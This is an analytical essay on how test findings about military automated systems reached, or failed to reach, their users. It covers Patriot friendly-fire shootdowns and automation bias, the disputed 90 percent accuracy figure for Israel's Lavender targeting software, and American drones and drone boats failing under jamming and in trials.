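CBS News also cites a 1997 exercise and reports that in one instance a Patriot with real missiles would have shot down a whole formation of four F-16s. The Green Flag figures come from a master's thesis by a Marine officer, Jeffrey Chlebowski, and concern an early version of Patriot. The 1993 test also covered other air defence systems. None of these figures gives an error rate for the Patriot used in 2003. But over fourteen years they consistently indicated a risk to friendly aircraft, and Green Flag had isolated missing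 IFF, the condition that proved fatal to the Tornado.

Analysts had already identified a possible remedy, which was to delay firing. UPI reported that in a simulation presented at a 1995 workshop, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds while in Patriot's range, and hostile aircraft for at least 90 seconds. If crews waited 60 seconds before firing, friendly fire would fall by 86 percent and no additional hostile aircraft would get through. The delay would have been much harder to apply in 2003, because the crews thought they were facing missiles. According to the British inquiry, the battery that shot down the Tornado had one minute to respond, and the delay would have used all of it.

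The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the upgraded Patriot had only four operational tests before the war, in which two of seven new missiles destroyed their targets. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting the target got more money and priority than preventing friendly fire.

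### Where the findings stopped

People in the Pentagon knew that Patriot endangered friendly aircraft. A 1996 Pentagon report mentioned "very high" levels of friendly fire in the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of encrypted IFF was no surprise after so many training exercises, and that it was still puzzled why nobody had found the will to fix it.

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information did not get into operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Users either never heard about the problem or heard about it and did little. The main omission in this case was therefore the failure to pass a known result on to the people who needed it.

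Part of the reason was administrative. When an operational test finds a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to plan a correction, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. No such duty existed for faults in training or doctrine. The evaluator could inform the commands responsible for training, but judged that it had no authority to make them act. Testers also tended to treat crew errors as isolated training problems that someone would fix later, and most were not fixed.

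Two other omissions contributed to this one. Patriot's safe use depended on operators making up for its known classification errors. The Army assumed they would, but according to Hawley no test ever checked that they could. Hawley also reviewed some twenty years of Patriot test reports and human-factors assessments. Crew problems had begun to show up in test results, yet he found no discussion in those documents of whether people could still supervise such a highly automated system, or whether their training was adequate.

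The same thing happened in 2006, when the Army tested software intended to correct the faults seen in Iraq. Simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words, and the evaluators concluded that operating the upgraded system required more training than the Army's standard provided. Those requesting the software's release nevertheless gave assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the crew problems. Hawley, who took part in the test, describes great pressure to approve the release and fix the problems later.

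### Established findings and Hawley's inferences

The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board both support three of Hawley's points. They found that crews were trained to trust the system, identified IFF failures and poor communication, and concluded that Patriot's settings or operating philosophy did not fit the war in Iraq.

Hawley goes further and tries to explain why. In 2004, at the request of the general in charge of Patriot training, he and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They concluded that designers had automated tasks without working out what was left for the operators, that apparent success in 1991 had made the Army complacent, and that drills had taught routines when crews needed judgement. The passages Hawley quotes from the Army's classified inquiry support the last point. The causal account as a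 whole is his expert reconstruction. He had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as what he had predicted.

Trust in Patriot explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a false symbol and fired. People also believed a false symbol in the F/A-18 case, but the director did not intend to fire when he gave his order. He was mistaken about which mode the batteries were in, and more scepticism about Patriot's accuracy would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

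### How a good record produces misplaced trust

Operators cannot see directly how reliable a system is, so they estimate it from their experience, from instructors and manuals, and from what their colleagues do. Experience misleads them when most of it comes from easy conditions.

A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating a success rate from a limited record makes this visible. After s successes in n trials, with no other knowledge, the estimated chance of success next time is

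(s + 1) / (n + 2)

An operator who has seen Patriot classify 98 tracks in a row correctly would, by Laplace's rule of succession, put the chance that it classifies the next one correctly at 99 percent. Suppose all 98 were aircraft on their proper routes with working transponders. The operator has seen no trials with aircraft that lack a transponder, and for those the same rule gives 50 percent, which amounts to not knowing. The operator misplaces trust by applying the 99 percent to them as well. More successes with ordinary traffic make this worse, because after 998 the pooled estimate rises to 99.9 percent while the operator still knows nothing about aircraft without transponders.

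Hawley describes a pattern found in research on automation, in which long periods of success make operators complacent and they stop making checks they would otherwise make. Operators who check less also notice fewer errors, which reinforces their complacency. Psychologists call the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automated advice. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current conditions.

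Patriot's record from 1991 was misleading in just this way. Patriots fired on no allied aircraft in that war, but according to UPI they were under "weapons hold", the strictest setting, which permits fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The record against missiles was weaker than it looked as well. The Army at first claimed nearly every Scud it had fired at. Congress's General Accounting Office found in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about nine percent of the reported intercepts, as Boese notes. (This does not mean that Patriot missed the other 91 percent, only that the proof for them was weaker.)

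Automation bias also appears outside the military. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on aircraft identification with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They compared advice from a human with advice from an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results.

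Describing an adviser as highly competent or less competent changed how much people relied on it, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This matters for test reports because a manual that gives a single high accuracy figure also describes a system as highly competent. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no incoming missile and answered to no commander. The curve also suggests that a short course could be risky if it gives soldiers only a little knowledge.

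The Army's 2006 test is closer to the real task of trained soldiers, though it was not a controlled experiment. The crews used software that had been changed in response to the inquiries, but they still had many of the same problems. Hawley thought the crews were so poorly prepared for the test that no one could cleanly separate the effects of the software from those of the training.

### Were crews and doctrine to blame?

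Some officers emphasised the role of people. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Lieutenant General Dan McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, told reporters that the risk of friendly fire depended on tactical discipline and had "nothing to do with technology". Coyle blamed doctrine, asking why Patriots were permitted to shoot at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war.

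Coyle's question is less damaging than it sounds, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so a ban on engaging aircraft would have saved neither jet. A ban on engaging anything without outside approval would have saved both, and the Air Force imposed one after White's death. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in the campaign, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley points out that crews facing ballistic missiles often have too little time to ask for approval.

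The case against the individual operators is weak. Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedure, and Hawley thinks the board that wanted the reprimand was judging with hindsight. Blame has also moved from crew to system in other accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses both the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John McCain*. The Navy initially blamed the destroyer's crew, but *Machine Failing* notes that later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

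There is a strong case that doctrine was at fault. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles, aircraft routes planned around the batteries, or a rule to wait for reclassification before firing might each have saved the Tornado without new tests. But doctrine depends on beliefs about the equipment. The Army taught crews to trust Patriot without question even though its own exercises gave reasons not to. The people who wrote the drills needed the results of those exercises as much as the operators did.

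A fuller test report would not have been enough by itself. The findings also had to reach someone early enough to change the training, and that person had to be obliged to act on them. The weakness of encrypted IFF had been well known for years, but nobody had fixed it. After 23 March, every commander in the theatre knew that Patriot could mistake a jet for a missile, but they still had no drilled procedure to fall back on.

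The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question a classification. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that operators still moved on before becoming truly proficient, and that similar errors continued in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned. Other systems have this problem too. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* again found many causes, some of them systemic.

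## The 90 percent accuracy figure for Israel's Lavender targeting system

Lavender is decision-support software that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the people who used it in Gaza learned that it had been right 90 percent of the time in a test, and the army dropped most of its checks because of that result. The US Army's findings about Patriot, by contrast, never became part of what its crews learned. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The officers are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that Lavender selects targets at all.

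### How the figure arose, according to the officers

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each commander, an officer had to cross-check evidence of his rank, find his address and establish that he was there. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

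Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned what these people had in common and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a paper on Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The training data for such a model include confirmed members and many people of unknown status, but no confirmed civilians. Rehak's co-author, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, explains that users can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target.

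At first Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, Abraham writes, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

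Officers still checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer, B., spent 20 seconds on each target, often just listening for a male voice. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. B. added that a strike still required an examination of the expected harm to bystanders.

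The officers disagree about timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only the first week or two, which would put most of it before the approval. Another said that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later, when ground forces had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army can have authorised relatively few of those strikes on the basis of the sample check.

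### The Israeli military's account

The Guardian published the military's reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of terrorist organisations, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The IDF's own description (2024, updated October 2026) adds that staff regularly update the database and verify its data. It says that a person's presence in the database cannot by itself justify an attack. An analyst must identify the target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that case. The IDF argues that the tools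 leave analysts better informed and less prone to error.

If officers worked this way in practice, the 90 percent figure matters much less. A wrong entry would only be a poor lead for an analyst to check. Commanders would then need the error rate of the whole process, which the IDF's description does not give. In a statement to The Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had, if anything, raised accuracy and reduced collateral damage.

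Much of the IDF's account concerns what its directives require, whereas the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true, since officers could have spent only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the directives required. But the two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that it scores people by their estimated likelihood of membership, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. An Israeli commander also described this kind of machine in a 2023 lecture, saying that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, while people made the final decisions. This evidence supports the officers' account of how the software works, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results.

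### The sample and the moving threshold

The checkers sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90 percent measures its precision, not how many members it missed. Precision is the right measure for someone deciding whom to attack, and the sample was large enough to estimate it fairly well. With 300 people, for example, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would be about 86 to 93 percent. However, that interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it applies only to the list as it stood when the checkers drew their sample.

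The list changed over time. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes similar pressure at the top. It cites an Israeli newspaper report that when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard the air force had struck 1,500 targets in about 48 hours, he asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

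Precision depends on the threshold and on how common members are in the population:

P = ms / (ms + (1 − m)f)

Here P is the precision, m is the share of members in the population, s is the share of members who score above the threshold, and f is the share of non-members who do. In an example with invented numbers, a system scores a million people, of whom 30,000 are members of an armed group. At the original threshold, it marks 60 percent of members and 0.2 percent of non-members. At a lower threshold, it marks 80 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members.

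| Situation | Members marked | Non-members marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 30,000 members | 18,000 | 1,940 | 90% |
| Lower threshold, 30,000 members | 24,000 | 9,700 | 71% |
| Original threshold, 10,000 members | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75% |
| Lower threshold, 10,000 members | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

If there are 30,000 members, lowering the threshold adds 13,760 people to the list, only 44 percent of whom are members. An officer who assumed each new name was a member would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though the list as a whole is still 71 percent accurate.

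Precision also falls when members are rarer, just as rarer enemy missiles lowered the share of real warnings in the Patriot example. Members could be rarer if an army had already killed many of them, or if it used the system in a district where few of them lived. But one officer said that fewer civilians remained in northern Gaza by the time ground forces arrived, which would raise precision there.

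The values of m, s and f for Lavender are not public. If its scores carry some information, lowering the threshold will usually reduce precision, but an outsider cannot calculate by how much. It is also unclear whether the same threshold was used for the list of 37,000 and the sample.

### What counted as correct

Abraham describes the standard for a correct answer in two ways. In one passage, the checkers judged "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the army knew that 10 percent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. The second standard is much narrower, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If, for example, the checkers counted 270 of 300 people as correct, but 45 of those 270 were police or civil defence workers, the accuracy for fighters would be 75 percent. Under the IDF's own rules, a lawful target must belong to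 an organised armed group or participate directly in hostilities, so a looser affiliation would not be enough.

The training data had the same ambiguity. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. The source warned that training the software on people who communicated like civilians would make it more likely to select civilians. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have marked many such selections as correct.

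War also changes the behaviour that the software measures. According to The Washington Post's sources, frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. In peacetime these may be useful signs of someone in hiding, but civilians who flee their homes also change addresses and phone numbers. A sample from two weeks into the war could not show how accurate the scores were during the months of displacement that followed. Developers may have adjusted for this, but neither the officers nor the IDF mentions any adjustment.

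B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If the people checking the sample confirmed only that the phone number belonged to a known member, they would have counted these mistakes as correct identifications.

Even a correctly identified man might have left home by the time the bomb fell. Software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked man entered his home, but hours could pass before the strike. In one case that Abraham reports, the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were inside. If 90 percent of marked men were members, and 80 percent of those (an invented figure) were still at home when the bomb fell, only 72 of 100 strikes would hit a member.

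The sample check did not cover harm to bystanders either. The officers said that software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, a house of ten counted as five people, even if several displaced families had moved in. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon (2026) reports that the IDF denies its directives ever automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths. Even a perfectly accurate target list would not remove this harm. In one officer's example, a Hamas member is at home with ten civilians, so a strike that kills everyone in the house kills ten bystanders along with the target.

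### One origin, many repetitions

Many later publications repeat the figure but add little independent evidence for it. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' original reports rely on the same accounts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the factors through which Lavender expands coercive power. This presents the result of one sample as a fixed property of the software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information on Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Woodcock and Rehak also rely partly on that journalism when they argue that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law.

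The largest new body of testimony comes from the documentary *NAZA*, whose directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about the film, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. This gives the earlier reports about location only limited support, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 article and the pair had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in investigative reports.

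The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September 2026, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. In October it added that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages of a much longer process. This second objection is fair when applied to their claims about how commanders approved strikes, but weaker when applied to the reported 20-second check, because by the IDF's own account intelligence analysts identify the targets. Later stages deal mainly with whether and how to strike, and might not catch a mistake about who someone is.

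### Accepting the errors and knowing what they were

Some of the officers defended the error rate. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter, and was willing to accept the mistakes. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That comparison is worth taking seriously, but judging it requires the error rate of human analysts under the same pressure, which none of the officers gives.

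The number of targets also matters. If the 90 percent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there, and the families living with them were also at risk. Ben Daniel argues that greater precision does not amount to restraint, because it makes many more attacks easier to justify. His essay accuses Israel of genocide, but this part of the argument rests on simple arithmetic, since a 10 percent error rate produces 10 mistakes in 100 attacks and 1,000 in 10,000.

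Even someone who considered a 10 percent error rate acceptable could be misled about where it applied. An officer approving a man marked at a lower threshold needed to know the accuracy for people at that threshold. The officers do not report that anyone repeated the sample check after the threshold changed. B. said that they had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which resembles the automation bias among Patriot crews.

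Missing information is only part of the explanation. According to the officers, the army knew that its brief check would not catch most of Lavender's mistakes. B. knew that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. People who knew this and carried on had accepted the errors, regardless of what the sample showed. Commanders and pilots who received only a list of approved targets may have known much less.

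Outsiders cannot establish how widely such knowledge was shared, because no test report is public. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender and three other Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but acknowledged in its accompanying release, *Gaza*, that it could not document when, where or how extensively the military used them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The exact sample size, the threshold at the time, the evidence the checkers used and their definition of a correct answer are unknown.

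Some of the missing data may not exist. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many others had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers told Abraham that the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The IDF replied in October 2026 that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes, and that this has led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Those reviews cannot be used to estimate Lavender's error rate unless the IDF chose the incidents at random. If the officers are right, the IDF may not be able to tell how often the men it attacked on Lavender's recommendation were members of an armed group.

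## Drones and drone boats that met jamming, weather and traffic in use

A drone crash is easier to notice than a wrong name on a target list. Since 2024, reporters have described American-made drones that lost their way in Ukraine and drone boats that stalled or collided off California. Some of these failures happened in trials, which are meant to find faults. For those that happened in war, it matters whether anyone had first tested the vehicle in the same conditions. Jamming is the condition that comes up most often.

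### What a drone has to do without its signals

Most small drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. They use satellite signals, such as GPS, to calculate their position, and a radio link to receive the operator's commands and send back the camera's picture. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out. An enemy can also broadcast false satellite signals (spoofing), and the receiver may then calculate a wrong position without detecting a fault.

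When jamming blocks satellite positioning, a drone must estimate its position from its speed, heading and flight time, and the error grows as it flies. A drone flying 10 kilometres at 25 metres per second takes 400 seconds. If its software fails to correct for a crosswind of 3 metres per second, it arrives 1.2 kilometres off course. Some drones reduce the error by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, but fog or fresh snow can defeat that method. Weather therefore matters more when GPS is jammed. Separate tests of jamming in clear weather and of fog with GPS working do not show how a drone performs when it faces both.

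When the radio link fails, the operator can no longer see, steer or call off the drone. The drone then follows a preprogrammed rule, such as to land, fly home or carry on, and it needs a position fix to fly home. Some attack drones have terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to a target the operator has already picked. The California company Neros calls this critical where communications are cut, as Terrill reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The software must track the target in the camera image until impact, and without the link nobody can intervene if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A test with good signals may barely exercise these functions.

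Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who volunteered with a Ukrainian drone team, recorded the results of its flights with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. *Beyond the Gauntlet*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that 43 percent of flights ended with the warhead exploding on the target and that enemy jamming defeated 31 percent. Excluding the jammed flights, the success rate was 62 percent (43 of every 69). A test range without jammers would therefore have given a success rate 19 points too high, assuming the jammed flights would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. On the same assumption, the success rate would be only about 25 percent where jamming stopped 60 percent of flights. One team's figures cannot represent a whole front.

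### American drones in Ukraine

Skydio, a Silicon Valley company, sent hundreds of its best drones to Ukraine. In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian electronic warfare kept sending them off course and many were lost, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024). Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told the newspaper that American drones had a reputation in Ukraine for performing worse than others, according to Babel, and the company set out to build a new fleet.

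Anduril, an American maker of drones and control software, had similar trouble. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, published in November 2025, reports that the company sent about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like miniature helicopters, early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter said the drones struggled against Russian jamming and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan.

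Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that its updated model, Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, showed that the company had learned. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a public statement in which the company went further, acknowledging that its Ghost and Altius drones had struggled early on, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. That range describes drones in Ukraine generally and is not a measurement of either model.

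Altius is a winged drone that can carry a camera or explosives. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost connection and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had taken out hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. Britain announced a £30 million contract that month to supply more of them for the Black Sea, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied. These accounts can all be true, because the later drones were an "advanced" version for a different setting. Chomsky's article treats the two deliveries as one, placing the 100 drones from 2023 under the Black Sea contract.

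No test report from before these deliveries is public, so outsiders cannot establish that the reporting was incomplete. The makers may never have tested their drones against strong jamming, they may have done so and told the buyers, or Ukrainian units may have known the risk and taken the drones because they needed any they could get. The remark about misunderstood jamming favours the first explanation for Ghost, but it comes from one anonymous person. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment because information on weapons' effectiveness is restricted.

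Outsiders can at least examine public claims about these systems. Anduril has described Altius as battle-ready, but that description does not specify the conditions in which it works. A US Army spokesman gave more detail about Ghost X after a large exercise in Germany in January 2025, where one of the drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor, which it says it has fixed. The spokesman said that the model had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude settings but needed better power management in extreme cold. He gave no temperatures, but a unit commander would still know from his statement to be cautious about using the drone in extreme cold.

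### Jamming on a test range

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska flying prototype attack drones against jammers while a reporter from Defense News (2025) watched. A drone from the company AV, which did not need satellites to navigate, repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. A drone from another company, Dragoon, flew past its target and burst into flames. Both companies got closer to their targets by the end of the trial. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, said it was too early to tell how much of the trouble was due to jamming and how much to software bugs.

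This trial was especially useful because the prototypes crashed on a remote range, before any of the armed services had agreed to buy them, and because officials discussed the results with reporters. It also showed why a design feature cannot replace a test result. Judging by its design, a drone that navigates without satellites should have been well prepared for jamming.

Such trials are rare for small companies. Albon (2025) found in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the five firms that brought drones or radios to Alaska had never flown them outside a laboratory. Few have access to a suitable range, and interfering with GPS or communications requires approval under the rules of the Pentagon and the civilian aviation and communications regulators, so a test without jamming is the easiest to arrange.

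A report also has to record how strong the jamming was. Soldiers' jamming equipment often proved ineffective in the Alaska exercises, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures*. In open terrain, a jammer's signal is a hundred times stronger at 100 metres than at 1,000, so "tested under jamming" can cover very different trials. Brandon Tseng of the American company Shield AI gave a distance for a drone his company tested in June 2024. GovExec (2024) quotes him as saying that it flew within 1,000 metres of jammers with no effect. Some people in NATO and the United States doubted the result because every other drone had failed there, and insisted on a trial at the front. The case shows that a manufacturer could test a drone against jamming before a customer relied on it, even during the war.

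### Boats that stalled, sped up and collided

The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command, whereas Ukraine steers most of its sea drones remotely. Three American trials went wrong in 2025. Reporters learned of the first from a Navy follow-up report that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts. Jeans used interviews and video to describe the other two for Reuters that August. None of these accounts mentions jamming.

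| Date | What happened | Reported cause | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled; crews towed them ashore until 9 a.m. the next day | A software fault | The Navy said it handled the exercise safely; Anduril said it fixed the fault before testing resumed |
| Weeks before the July collision | A BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it; rescuers pulled the captain from the water | Software failures and human error | The Navy and BlackSea declined to comment |
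| July 2025 | A Saronic boat stalled, and a BlackSea boat struck it and vaulted over its deck | Software failures and human error | The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment |

Accounts differ on how many boats failed in the first incident, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 in May. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled, while Anduril's statement refers to "several". Four sailors warned in the follow-up report of safety violations and of misguidance by the company's representatives. They said people could die unless someone fixed and checked the software's settings immediately. The public accounts don't show whether their warning reached the teams running the later trials, or whether it would have applied to those boats.

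A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that the later two incidents involved breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. One company's boat and another's software can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. In the collision, one vessel was also lying still in the other's path, a traffic condition that is easy to leave out of a test. Video shows the fast boat hitting a wave and riding up before the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). A demonstration in which every boat keeps moving cannot show whether the software would avoid one that has stopped.

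In April 2025 the Navy office that buys drone boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward". That could be a fair account of the demonstration despite the later failures. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month while trials were revealing basic faults in them. After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

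### Thirty thousand drones before the jamming phase

In 2026 the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme left jamming to a later phase, though it was already placing large orders. The programme buys cheap one-way attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets, and higher-scoring companies receive larger orders. At the first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning in February and March, about 100 troops flew drones from 25 companies after two hours' training on each, according to DroneXL (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* adds that the troops had to find and attack a stationary target. Eleven companies then qualified for orders totalling 30,000 drones. Breaking Defense reported that Travis Metz, the programme manager, said the second phase would add electronic warfare and the loss of GPS and communications.

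The Pentagon chose its first 30,000 drones before running the phase in which it planned to jam them. It announced this sequence, so anyone following the programme could know what the first scores left out, but a squad that receives one of the drones may not know. The scores may also hide differences that matter under jamming. The winner, Skycutter's Shrike, can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt (Axios, *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). The cable also makes a drone harder to pilot and rules out a second attack run if the pilot breaks off the first.

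Results from the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, came out in September. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone, and the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Officials said that all 11 types evaluated at long distance had reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. The improvement is probably real, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 24 percent may be the share of individual drones that succeeded, while a type could be counted as reaching 15 kilometres after a single good flight out of many.

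The announcement that Harper quotes gives no results under jamming. Perennial Autonomy, which came first in the long-range category, says its drones proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions", without specifying them. The testers may well have jammed the drones as planned and withheld the results to keep them from the enemy, so incomplete reporting to the buyers cannot be established here either. They did have enough flights, an average of about 81 per type, to report results separately for each condition. If half of those flights took place under jamming and half of the jammed flights succeeded, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 35 to 65 percent. Though wide, that interval would be enough to distinguish a drone that usually works under jamming from one that almost never does.

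Combat use has not supplied the information missing from test reports. On 28 February 2026 US forces first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from an Iranian design, in the war with Iran. DefenseScoop lists anti-jamming features and autonomy among its capabilities, and the American commander in the region called the drones "indispensable", according to The Washington Times (2026). But Robotics Press' *LUCAS public unveil by Pentagon* notes that his command had released no performance data, such as hit rates, so readers cannot tell from his praise how LUCAS copes with jamming.

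### Learning by fielding

Anduril and many officials argue that early failure followed by quick repair produces better weapons than years of testing. This argument is persuasive in large part because the enemy adapts. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said Ukrainian makers had told her they revised their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon ran its Gauntlet competitions every six months. That would allow about 13 revisions between competitions. A two-year test could end up measuring how well a drone resisted jammers that the enemy no longer used. Delay also leads to deaths if soldiers have to fight without a drone that would have helped them.

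Anduril's engineers worked beside Ukrainian units to redesign the Ghost drone and delivered the new version, Ghost X, in under two years. The company says Ghost X later met performance standards both in Ukraine and in the US government's own jamming tests. Cheap drones can be worthwhile even if they fail often. Thirty FPV drones at $500 to $1,000 each cost less than one guided American munition at $50,000 or more, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. However, each drone also takes up a pilot's time.

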